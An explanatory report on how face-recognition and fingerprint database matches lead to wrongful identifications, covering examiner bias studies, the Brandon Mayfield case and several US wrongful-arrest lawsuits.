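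Requiring other evidence before a line-up keeps the case from resting on the line-up, but it doesn't make the witness any better at rejecting a lookalike. Suppose the other evidence is ten times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. It raises the probability of guilt from 31 to 82 percent before anyone shows the witness a photograph, and her choice of a possible lookalike then raises it only to 87 percent.

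A line-up is even weaker evidence if the person who views it never saw the crime. Fitzgerald mentions a Detroit case in which police showed the photographs to a security guard who hadn't witnessed the theft. Someone who knows the culprit only from camera footage can only repeat the reviewer's comparison, but from memory. According to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, police wrongly arrested at least seven people after building a line-up around a face match.

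### What a reviewer learns about the candidates

A reviewer, unlike the shop assistant, may know a good deal about Cole besides his face. Stewart and Kukucka tested how such details affect face comparisons in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). They asked 149 American adults, none known to be professionals, to act as face examiners. Each participant compared a picture from a real surveillance camera with three candidates supposedly returned by a face search. All three were presumably innocent people whose pictures the researchers had found online. Participants then repeated the task with a second camera picture and three new candidates.

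In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a short fact, which appeared on the screen. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who identified somebody, 51 percent chose the man with the convictions, 26 percent the prisoner and 23 percent the coastguard. People also rated the face of the man with convictions as slightly more like the culprit's.

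A record of similar crimes might be a reasonable ground for suspecting someone, but it has no bearing on how alike two faces are. A reviewer who accepts Cole as a match partly because of his shoplifting conviction passes on the result as though it were based only on his face. The detective then reads about the same conviction in the file and counts it again as evidence against him.

The prisoner had a perfect alibi, so nobody should have chosen him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some people noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the dates. This is plausible because only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when later asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. The result is therefore poor evidence that people knowingly disregard evidence that rules a candidate out, but a busy reviewer could also miss the dates.

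In the other task, each candidate had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, again assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the similarity of the candidate with 98 at 4.2 on average, compared with 3.6 for the one with 90 and 3.2 for the one with 84. But the scores did not affect whom they identified, and each candidate received about a third of the choices.

The candidates with scores were white, those with biographies were black, and most of the participants were white. People find faces of another ethnicity harder to compare, and context tends to have more influence on difficult comparisons, so the results don't establish that scores are harmless and biographies are not. The candidates also didn't look much like the people in the camera pictures. Stewart and Kukucka expect stronger effects with the closer lookalikes that a real search returns, but they did not test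 any.

### Examiners who changed their minds

Even experienced examiners can change their judgements when they hear something about a case. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years of experience. For each expert, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the experiment, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

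A colleague then gave each expert a pair of prints he had judged before, but told him it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 train bombings in Madrid. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested at some point but didn't know this was the test. They could take as long as they liked, and the colleague told them to ignore the background information and judge only the prints. Three said the prints definitely did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one kept to his original judgement.

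Four out of five is a striking but very imprecise result. If the five were a random sample of examiners, the share who would change their minds could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. The study also had no comparison group that judged old pairs again without the misleading story, and some examiners might have changed their minds anyway. Dror and colleagues reply that even one susceptible expert in five would have serious implications.

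The story was also unusually strong, and it pushed the experts away from a match, whereas a detective's message that a computer has found the suspect would push an examiner towards one. Stewart and Kukucka describe another experiment by Dror and Charlton that used more ordinary information. Fingerprint examiners who heard that a suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements. The effect was stronger for difficult prints. It is reasonable to expect something similar when an examiner hears about a face match, but the misleading information did not come from a machine in either experiment.

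### Bias that passes on and bias that grows

Context can affect a single examiner or spread through a case. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, by Dror, Morgan and colleagues, describes two ways it can spread. In a bias cascade, irrelevant information passes from one stage to the next. In the paper's example, an officer who collects evidence at a crime scene later analyses it in the laboratory, and what he saw and heard at the scene can influence his interpretation. The same would happen if a note about Cole's conviction accompanied his photograph from the reviewer to the next person who compares it with the frame.

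In a bias snowball, results influence one another, so the bias grows as the evidence accumulates. An examiner who knows that DNA from a bite matches a suspect may be more likely to conclude that the suspect's teeth match the bite mark. A court then hears about the DNA twice, once directly and once through the opinion about the teeth. Dror and colleagues call this double counting.

Suppose the thief left a shoe print on the shop floor. An examiner who knows nothing else about the case says the print fits the suspect's shoes for 80 percent of guilty suspects and 10 percent of innocent ones. If he has heard that a witness chose the suspect, he says so for 90 percent of the guilty and 30 percent of the innocent. His opinion that the print fits should then multiply the odds of guilt by 3 instead of 8.

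A detective who treats the face match, the witness and the shoe print as independent evidence will start with odds of 0.45 from the match, multiply them by 12 for the witness and by 8 for the shoe print, and be 98 percent sure that the suspect is guilty. But the multiplier for the witness falls to 1.5 if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike, and the multiplier for the shoe print falls to 3 if the examiner knows about the witness. The probability of guilt is then 67 percent, so about one suspect in three would be innocent. If the examiner had heard nothing about the case, the shoe print would have kept its multiplier of 8, because a face search doesn't select people for their shoes, and the probability would have been 84 percent.

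A witness's identification can also influence how an investigator sees the original match. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which mock investigators compared four suspects with a composite picture of a culprit. They judged that the picture looked most like the suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly identified, although the researchers had picked him at random. A detective who looks at the blurred frame again after the shop assistant has chosen Cole may likewise see a better resemblance than before. He could sincerely report that he had checked the match himself, even though the witness's choice had influenced his check and the match had influenced the witness's choice.

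Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that police, examiners and courts influence one another too much to work as independent checks. If three independent checks each miss one false match in five, only one false match in 125 gets past all of them. If every check fails for the same reason, such as a close resemblance, as many as one in five can get through. Dror adds that experience and willpower give little protection, because people are usually unaware of the influence.

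The evidence for this chain is strongest at the beginning. Argueta and colleagues used real software to find the lookalikes in their line-ups, although the witnesses were students and the crimes imaginary. Stewart and Kukucka told people that a search had returned the candidates, but invented the scores and chose the faces by other means. The evidence that one examiner's result affects another's comes from older work on confessions, alibis and plea bargains, and applying it to face matches is an inference. None of these experiments followed a false match from the search through a witness to a later examiner, and none measured a figure that could replace the invented 30 percent for an examiner who has heard that a witness chose the suspect.

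## The false fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield

In May 2004, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its examiners mistook another man's fingerprint on evidence from a bombing in Madrid for his. The record is detailed enough to trace the error from the database search to the arrest. Dror, Charlton and Péron later used this error to mislead the experts in their experiment.

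The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* in 2006. Unusually for such an inquiry, its investigators knew whose finger had made the mark, so they could check each feature the FBI had relied on against the right print.

### From a plastic bag to an arrest

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. Two of the fingerprints on the bag were good enough to use. The FBI received images of them through Interpol on 13 March and sharper images the next day, according to the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*.

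Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint laboratory, marked seven features on one of the two prints for the software to use in its search. On 15 March, he searched databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. Each search returned up to 20 candidates, and Green began comparing them with the print on 16 March. He found no match among the military and government employees or the suspected terrorists. On the list from criminal records, the fourth-ranked candidate appeared to match. This was the left index finger of Mayfield, whom police had arrested as a teenager for car burglary but who was not convicted. Once Green had decided that the prints matched, he stopped comparing the other candidates, which was the laboratory's normal practice.

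The FBI required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the FBI on contract. Massey confirmed the match on 19 March, and agents began watching Mayfield around the clock that afternoon.

The Spanish police doubted the match from the start, at first because their other suspects were local Moroccans and an American seemed out of place. On 13 April, after comparing the prints themselves, they reported a negative result. They used "negative" both when they had ruled a person out and when they couldn't decide, so the FBI didn't know which they meant. Two days later, the FBI's laboratory told the agents in charge of the case that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. On 21 April, Wieners explained the FBI's reasoning to Spanish officials in Madrid, who agreed to look again.

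Reporters began asking about an American suspect. The FBI feared that Mayfield would flee, and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, meaning someone whose testimony matters to a case and who might not answer a summons. On 19 May, the Spanish police told the FBI that the mark came from the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went home the next day, after two weeks in jail. On 24 May, the court dismissed the case against him and the FBI apologised.

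### A lookalike from 47 million people

Fingerprint examiners look mainly at the places where a ridge ends or splits in two. Ten such places in the mark had counterparts in both men's prints, in roughly the same positions and with the same number of ridges between them. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, the chapter on how the error happened, lists this resemblance as the first cause. In published examples, prints from different people had shared at most eight or nine such places. The investigators called the resemblance extremely unusual, but they found no systematic study of how rare such resemblances are, so their description rests on what examiners happened to have noticed.

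That experience may be a poor guide to searches of 47 million people's prints. Kenneth Moses, an outside expert who also matched the mark to Mayfield, said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing eight features, and that many American laboratories treated eight as a comfortable number. That standard was safe enough for suspects detectives had found in other ways, but it may have been too lenient for candidates software had picked because their prints were similar to the mark.

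It is less clear that Green trusted the software too much. Some members of a panel of seven fingerprint experts, whom the FBI had asked to review the error, thought the power of the computer match had led him to expect an identification. The Inspector General rejected this explanation. The software had offered 20 candidates, Green had picked the fourth, and he had searched at least seven other marks from Madrid without identifying anyone. He knew that most searches end that way. The case is therefore poor evidence of automation bias. The resemblance itself misled Green, though he would probably never have encountered it without the search.

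### Features read back from the clear print

An examiner who looks at a clear print on file and then at a blurred mark may begin to see the print's features in the mark. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, and it is a form of confirmation bias.

The seven features Green marked for the search record what he saw before he knew of Mayfield's print. After comparing the mark with that print, he changed five of the features. He reread three splits as ridge endings and one ending as a split, and he moved another feature down by one ridge. All five changes brought his reading of the mark closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's print later showed that Green's first reading had been right on four of the five.

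Green also added features. Within a week he had charted 15 points of agreement with Mayfield's print, but five of them corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. The investigators and their experts found little or no support for those five in the mark. Of the other ten, Green had correctly identified the type of feature, such as a ridge ending or a split, for only three.

The extra points made the match look stronger but were not evidence for it. If Green could see a ridge ending in a smudge because Mayfield's print had one there, he might have seen something else in the smudge when comparing it with another man's print. A feature that an examiner would find no matter who the suspect was should not change the odds that the suspect left the print.

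The same thing happened with smaller details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. Wieners had found a pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but they appeared in one of Mayfield's army prints and not in another impression of the same finger from the same day, or in the prints from his arrest. Other small details in the mark did not fit Mayfield, and the examiners seem to have attributed these to ordinary distortion. None of the small details they relied on corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints.

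Green told the investigators that when he compared prints, he routinely ignored the features he had marked for the search. FBI rules did not require him to record his first reading of the mark or explain why he changed it.

### Too many explanations

Examiners followed a rule that a single difference they could not explain between two prints ruled out an identification. The prints in this case differed in many ways, but the FBI's examiners said they had noticed several of the differences and explained them.

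The most obvious difference was in the upper left of the mark, where clear details matched nothing in Mayfield's prints. Wieners said this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Green decided that it came from a second touch, either by another person or by a part of Mayfield's finger that nobody had recorded. The second touch would have had to line up with the ridges of the first, with equal pressure, and leave none of the crossed or misaligned ridges that usually indicate a double touch. The Inspector General did not rule this out, but found the evidence for it mixed at best.

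The distances between features also didn't match. Two features were 1.52 millimetres apart in the mark and 1.09 millimetres apart in Mayfield's print. Green attributed such differences to the finger slipping or twisting. But some distances were longer in the mark than in Mayfield's print, while others, running in much the same direction, were shorter. The inquiry's experts thought slipping or twisting could not adequately explain this.

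The Inspector General concluded that each explanation was plausible on its own but that there were too many of them. Suppose an identification depends on four independent explanations, each 80 percent likely to be true. The chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent (0.8⁴). An examiner who asks whether each difference could have an innocent cause will answer yes four times and may never notice how low the combined probability is.

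The inquiry's investigators thought "inconclusive" would have been a better answer. FBI examiners rarely gave that answer when both prints were good enough to compare. If they could neither identify nor exclude someone, they usually declared the mark of no value, and the agents on the case never heard about the possible suspect. The inquiry's experts feared that in a terrorism case this could push an examiner towards a match, because the alternative was to say nothing about a man who might be a bomber.

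### Why four experts were little better than one

Green, Massey, Wieners and Moses all attributed the mark to Mayfield. Moses's opinion seemed the most independent. Mayfield's lawyers had picked him from three names the FBI laboratory recommended, but he formally served the court. *More than Zero* (2005), a law-review article on fingerprint errors, explains that his report therefore went directly to the judge. On 19 May, the day the Spanish police named Daoud, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's.

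Their agreement was weak evidence partly because all four examiners compared the mark with the same very similar print. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examiner declares a match for 90 percent of marks that the suspect did leave. If the suspect is innocent, the examiner still declares a match one time in 1,000 when the suspect's print is an ordinary stranger's, and half the time when it closely resembles the mark. Each examiner who declares a match then multiplies the odds that the suspect left the mark by 900 for an ordinary print, but by only 1.8 for a close lookalike. With a lookalike, three more examiners agreeing with the first raise the odds less than sixfold.

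Even that depends on each expert having judged without knowing what the others had concluded, and here they did know. Every FBI verifier knew the first examiner's conclusion, so Massey knew Green's. Wieners knew Green's and Massey's, and admitted that his respect for them had biased him. Moses described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

Members of the expert panel thought this knowledge had tainted the later examinations, but the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that it had. Massey refused to be interviewed and had left no notes, but he had waited for the original ink prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for work. The investigators also pointed out that Moses, who had no colleague to please, made the same mistake. That is a good reason to doubt that office loyalty was necessary for the error, but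 it doesn't show that someone who had heard no earlier conclusion would have made it.

The practice was worrying whether or not it influenced Massey. FBI examiners said verifiers hardly ever refused to confirm an identification. Wieners had not had to settle any such disputes since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The lack of disputes may mean that first examiners were very careful, or that verification caught few of their mistakes.

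The judge also never learned of disagreement inside the laboratory. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally around the time of the identification. Both noticed differences, but neither had time to finish. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. The sworn statement supporting the arrest left out their concerns and said that both Massey and Wieners had verified a "100% identification", although Wieners had not made a full examination of his own at the time.

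### What the match did to the other evidence

The agents found nothing to connect Mayfield with the bombing. In April, one wrote that searches of his home and office had produced no link and that neither he nor his wife had a valid passport. Another remarked that if Mayfield was guilty, he was "one cool customer".

The lack of any record of foreign travel should have counted as a reason to doubt the match, because it made it less likely that Mayfield had touched a bag in Spain. The agents considered that he might have touched it in the United States before someone else took it abroad. But the sworn statement said that since no record existed, he might have travelled under a false name, and that he might use false documents to flee. The Inspector General called the inference about false documents unfounded. It was drafted before agents searched his home, and the officials questioned about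 it could cite no evidence for it at that stage except the fingerprint.

The investigation also led Mayfield to behave in ways that looked suspicious. His wife noticed footprints in the carpet after a secret search. Investigators were following Mayfield, and he began driving into car parks, waiting and leaving again, as if to check for them. His apparent awareness of being watched became one of the reasons for arresting him quickly.

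The FBI also gave little weight to the Spanish police's doubts. Its representative in Madrid wrote after the April meeting that the Spanish police "seemed satisfied", and the sworn statement repeated this in similar words. The judge took the statement to mean that the Spanish police accepted the identification. The representative later told investigators that they had agreed only to re-examine the print. The laboratory had restated its confidence without first asking why the Spanish examiners disagreed.

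### Mayfield's religion and legal work

Mayfield is a Muslim, and in a child custody dispute he had represented a man who was later convicted of conspiring to wage war against the United States. Some people, including Mayfield in a lawsuit, alleged that his religion had led the FBI to identify him.

The inquiry found that Mayfield's religion had no part in the original identification. When Green decided that the prints matched, he knew only a record number and which finger the print came from. The records he then opened gave Mayfield's name, arrest and military fingerprinting, but not his religion, his occupation or his marriage to a woman born in Egypt. The FBI learned of his religion only after its laboratory had identified him and agents had begun to investigate.

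By the time the Spanish police disagreed with the identification in April, the examiners knew about Mayfield's religion and his client. Wieners admitted that if the man identified had been more like the repairman in the Maytag washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically and caught the mistake. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's legal work, his religion and other facts from the investigation probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider, but that the closeness of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence mattered more. Some officials also said that religion had been a factor in the wider investigation. The Inspector General judged that the investigation was driven by the fingerprint and that agents would have used the same methods on anyone.

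If an examiner became more confident in the fingerprint match because of Mayfield's clients or beliefs, agents who weighed both the match and his background were counting the same information twice.

### What the FBI changed

When the FBI's examiners first saw Daoud's prints, two of them still suggested that Mayfield had made the bottom of the mark and Daoud the top. After working through the night of 23 May, the laboratory declared the mark of no value, which withdrew the identification without clearing Mayfield. In June, it identified the mark as Daoud's. The FBI at first blamed a poor digital image, but the investigators found that the image had been good enough for the examiners to avoid the error.

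The laboratory reviewed its procedures and took corrective action with the examiners. According to the *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, the laboratory also re-examined earlier database identifications made from digital prints and began checking the cases of prisoners awaiting execution whose convictions or sentences might have rested on an FBI fingerprint match.

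By 2006, the FBI had announced more detailed procedures, fuller written records and research into objective standards for a match. It also planned blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion, with some non-matching pairs mixed in as decoys. Without decoys, the second examiner could guess that conclusion just from being sent the prints.

The Inspector General thought some of these measures did not go far enough. He wanted examiners to record what they saw in a mark before looking at any suspect's print, the step most directly aimed at Green's error. He also recommended reviewing old cases in which examiners had identified the suspect from a single mark through a database search.

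### How often this happens

The case shows that experienced examiners can read features of a clear print into a blurred mark and explain away the differences. It can't show how much each cause contributed to the error, because all of them were present together. Much of the evidence about the examiners' thinking also comes from interviews held after they knew they had been wrong.

Ken Smith, a member of the expert panel, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistakes by certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which began with a computer search. This suggests that Mayfield's case was not an isolated one, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many correct identifications began with a computer search.

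His count also includes only errors that came to light. The error in Mayfield's case came to light because suspects blew themselves up during a police raid on a flat near Madrid, and officers found papers there with Daoud's name on them. Daoud's prints were already on file after an immigration offence. If the papers had burned, the FBI would still have had the Spanish objections, which it had already dismissed once, and testimony from an expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers that the print was Mayfield's.

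## Arrests after face recognition searches

Most of what the public knows about wrongful arrests after face recognition searches comes from lawsuits. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives only the plaintiff's side, but it often quotes police notes and warrant applications. These quotations are better evidence of what an officer knew or thought than a lawyer's inferences are.

### Robert Williams and the line-up

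In October 2018, a camera recorded a man stealing watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police later used a frame from the footage to search a database that included driving licence photographs, and the search returned a photograph of Robert Williams. In their report to the Detroit police, they warned that the result was only a lead and not probable cause.

A detective then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the footage but had not seen the theft in person, so the line-up only appeared to provide the additional evidence that the warning called for.

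Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit. Williams has said that he held the frame beside his face during questioning, and that an officer then remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024, according to White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, which does not name him.

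### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, over the incident. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later. Dillon is suing Jacksonville Beach, the officer who investigated him, and the sheriff and a sergeant in neighboring Jacksonville.

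The ACLU represents Dillon. Some claims in its complaint quote police documents, some are based on Dillon's memory, and the rest are made "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they think are true but can't yet document.

The morning after the incident, an officer viewed the restaurant's footage and attached two phone photographs to his report. Dillon's lawyers believe that he photographed the computer screen and that the police used those pictures, or similar ones, as the probe image for the search. The lawyers describe the man's face as partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. If they are right about the source, photographing the screen added glare and lost detail, and the police could have copied the original file instead.

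The "93 percent" has better support. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the suspect to other agencies, and Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied by email on 15 December. O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon", and the warrant application later used the same words. A similarity score of 93 does not mean a 93 percent chance that the two images show the same person, and O'Connell apparently didn't know how many other candidates the search had returned or what they had scored. It is also unclear which software produced the result. ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), the first version of the lawsuit, named a Florida system called FACES, which held more than 38 million images in 2022, but the amended version no longer identifies the system.

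O'Connell called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon remembers saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. He remembers O'Connell replying, "I'm convinced it's you." The complaint alleges that O'Connell kept no record of the call. If Dillon's memory is right, O'Connell was already certain when the only evidence against Dillon was a face recognition score and O'Connell's own comparison of two pictures.

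The restaurant's manager, who was working on the night of the incident, told O'Connell that she had been too busy to hear everything the man said to the girl, but she had seen him several times before and considered him a regular. In January 2024, more than two months after the incident, another officer showed her six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was completely sure. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

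People are usually better at recognising someone they have seen repeatedly than a stranger they saw once, so the manager's choice may have seemed unusually strong evidence. But a regular customer was very unlikely to live 300 miles away. Her account therefore gave O'Connell reason to doubt the match as well as to believe it. According to the complaint, the warrant application included her choice of photograph but left out her description of the man as a regular.

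O'Connell had also requested number-plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles over three days around the incident. No reader in the county had recorded either vehicle. A record of Dillon's truck near the restaurant would have been good independent corroboration. The lack of one was weaker evidence in his favour, because a driver can miss the cameras or borrow a car. The complaint says that O'Connell left the negative result out of the application, along with Dillon's denial and the scar.

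Invented numbers show how much such omissions can matter. Suppose the match alone gave a 31 percent chance that Dillon was the man, as in the earlier search at one in a million. A judge who treated the manager's choice as ordinary eyewitness evidence would raise that to 84 percent. Now suppose that the judge knew three more things:

- An innocent suspect would be a lookalike, so the manager's choice multiplies the odds by only 1.5.
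- Plate readers record half of the drivers who visit the county, so the blank result halves the odds.
- The manager would be 20 times as likely to call the culprit a regular if he were somebody other than Dillon.

The odds fall from 0.45 to about 0.017, a probability of less than 2 percent.

The footage also contained a lead that didn't depend on the man's face. He collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably used an app, and the restaurant might have had his telephone number or payment details. Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked for them. The case file has no entries from 19 January to 31 July 2024, when O'Connell requested the warrant.

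Afterwards, none of the agencies accepted responsibility for the decision. Jacksonville Beach police said only the State Attorney's Office decides whether a warrant goes forward. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office had supplied the "93% match", said he would probably throw out anyone who brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause. His office declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

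### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the search that the judge didn't hear about

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a false Texas driving licence. The teller refused and he left, but the cameras recorded his face clearly. Diario Judicial, a Spanish-language legal news site, reports Osorio's allegation that Detective Ryan Kilmer then ran a frame through face recognition software, which linked it to an arrest photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer allegedly decided, for unknown reasons, that the profile was Osorio's.

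Pictures filed in the lawsuit reportedly show two Black men with facial hair who otherwise have little in common, with different heads, features and skin tones. If that description is fair, the error had a different cause from the one in Mayfield's case, where a very close resemblance misled the examiners. Kilmer either trusted the software over his own eyes or hardly looked, and both would be automation bias.

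Osorio lived in Nebraska. Police arrested him in Florida on 9 January 2025, according to Diario Judicial, and he remained in custody until he was released on bail on 24 January. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024. The 2025 date is more credible because it comes with dates for the events that followed, including an indictment in March and dismissal on 7 May. Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was in the bank.

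Osorio sued Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing and asked for judgment on the pleadings. At that stage, before the parties have presented evidence, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that they would and let the case continue. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest that rests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

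A warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge and there would have been no probable cause without the misleading statements. Kilmer had sworn that he found the arrest photograph with investigative tools and that it matched the man in the video, but he didn't mention face recognition. Nothing else in his statement connected Osorio with the bank, and Meredith found "good reason" to think that a judge who knew the full story would have refused the warrant.

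Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had forbidden officers to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that earlier rulings forbade arrests based on unreliable evidence and recklessly false statements, and that the alleged conduct was obviously unlawful anyway. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then swears that he used investigative tools. Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought that trusting either without question was much the same in principle.

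The comparison understates the evidence, because a match can raise the odds a great deal, while a random answer doesn't change them at all. It fits the detective's position better, because the reported allegations include no positive reason, of the kind Grindrod requires, for Kilmer to think the software reliable.

Kilmer also relied on a case in which an officer had failed to check information from an FBI file. Meredith thought that failing to check AI output was materially different. The distinction has some merit, because a person at the FBI can answer for a record. But an accountable source can also be badly wrong, as the FBI was when it was absolutely confident about Mayfield's fingerprint.

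The ruling does not establish what Kilmer did. Meredith said later evidence might reveal more about what happened, and Kilmer could still win immunity.

### Why Porcha Woodruff lost her case

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had run video from a petrol station through face recognition software and put a photograph of her in a line-up, and the victim picked her. She spent ten hours in jail. The police later admitted that she was the wrong suspect.

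On 5 August 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. According to White, Levy found the arrest troubling but said Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer had not been immediately aware of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. The lawyer planned to appeal.

The two rulings are compatible. Levy asked what Woodruff had shown, while Meredith asked what would follow if Osorio's allegations were true. The officer in Woodruff's case had the victim's identification of her as well as the match, whereas Osorio alleges that Kilmer had only the match and hid its source. Neither court decided how reliable the software was or held that an officer may arrest someone on a match alone.

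Levy's ruling also doesn't mean that the officer had good reason to believe Woodruff guilty. Probable cause is a lower standard that doesn't require guilt to be more likely than not, so an officer could have enough evidence for a lawful arrest even when the suspect is probably innocent. In the earlier invented example, a witness's choice of a possible lookalike raised the probability of guilt only from 31 to 40 percent.

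The emphasis on what the officer knew may also put an investigator who never looks for contrary evidence in a better legal position than one who finds some and leaves it out. Woodruff's lawyer argued that the police should have kept investigating.

### A valid licence and an impersonator

Face recognition software at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had barred, and a police officer wrongly arrested him. Killinger was carrying a valid driving licence in his own name, but the officer suspected that someone at the state's motor vehicle department had conspired to provide it, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

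The casino's security director put the system's false positive rate at about 10 percent, and a former guard put it closer to 50 percent. If the director was right and meant that one alert in ten was false, the odds that Killinger was the barred man were 9 to 1 before he showed his licence. If one barred man in a thousand could produce a genuine licence in another name, while nearly every innocent customer could produce his own, the licence reduced those odds to 0.009 to 1, a probability of less than 1 percent.

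The conspiracy theory meant that the licence could not count as evidence against the identification, since a more convincing document would only have suggested that the conspiracy was more sophisticated. FBI agents had explained away the lack of any record that Mayfield had travelled abroad in much the same way.

A Reno detective, Monique Sheahan, later watched body camera footage of the man the casino had barred and saw that he was not Killinger. She found no evidence of a conspiracy. Court records reportedly show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. Citing the amended complaint, Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration and he had none. The casino has settled with Killinger, and his lawyers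 have asked the court to hold the city liable without a trial.

In another case, police in Florida arrested a father because an impersonator had used his photographs. The photographs did show him, so a careful reviewer would have been right to accept the match. To discover the mistake, the reviewer would have had to ask who had used the photographs.

### Officers who relied on one another

When Dillon insisted he was innocent, the deputy at his door answered, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Officers who carry out another agency's warrant usually have neither the probe image nor the candidate list, and may not know that a face recognition search took place.

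Several of the known cases crossed state lines. Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, spent about six months in custody after police in Fargo, North Dakota, asked for her arrest in July 2025. Fargo now faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to face recognition, ID Tech reports. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina and held him for nearly three months over a stolen car, according to Dillon's complaint. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. There is more reason to doubt a match when the suspect lives far from the crime, but it may also take longer for anyone with the case file to hear that suspect's side.

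An older case involved the same reliance on colleagues, with simpler technology. In 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and reported a match with a stolen vehicle. It was dark, and the officers in the car couldn't read the plate in the photograph, but they radioed the alert to their colleagues. A sergeant stopped Green without checking her plate against the number because he assumed the first officers had done so, but they had expected whoever made the stop to check it. Several officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before anyone compared the numbers.

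Police stopped Green in a dark Lexus saloon, although the stolen vehicle was a grey lorry. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned a judgment for the city and held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable. Any of the officers could have caught the error without special skill, but each had a reason to think that checking was somebody else's job. A face match gives officers even more reason to think so, because a reviewer may have sent it to them.

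### What happened to the contrary evidence

The table includes Nijeer Parks, whom police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested in 2019 after an officer visually confirmed a false match. The details for Dillon, Osorio and Parks are allegations, except that the charges were dropped.

| Person | Evidence against the match | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | His face differed from the one in the frame | An officer acknowledged the error only after the arrest, by Williams's account |
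| Dillon | The suspect was a regular customer, Dillon lived 300 miles away and had a scar, and no plate reader had recorded his vehicles | The investigating officer left it out of the warrant application |
| Osorio | He looked different and was at work in Nebraska | The detective did not check, and prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio proved where he had been |
| Woodruff | None that the officer immediately knew of, according to the judge | The officer obtained a warrant after the line-up |
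| Killinger | He had a valid licence in his own name | The officer suspected a conspiracy |
| Parks | He had an alibi miles from the crime | Police jailed him for ten days |
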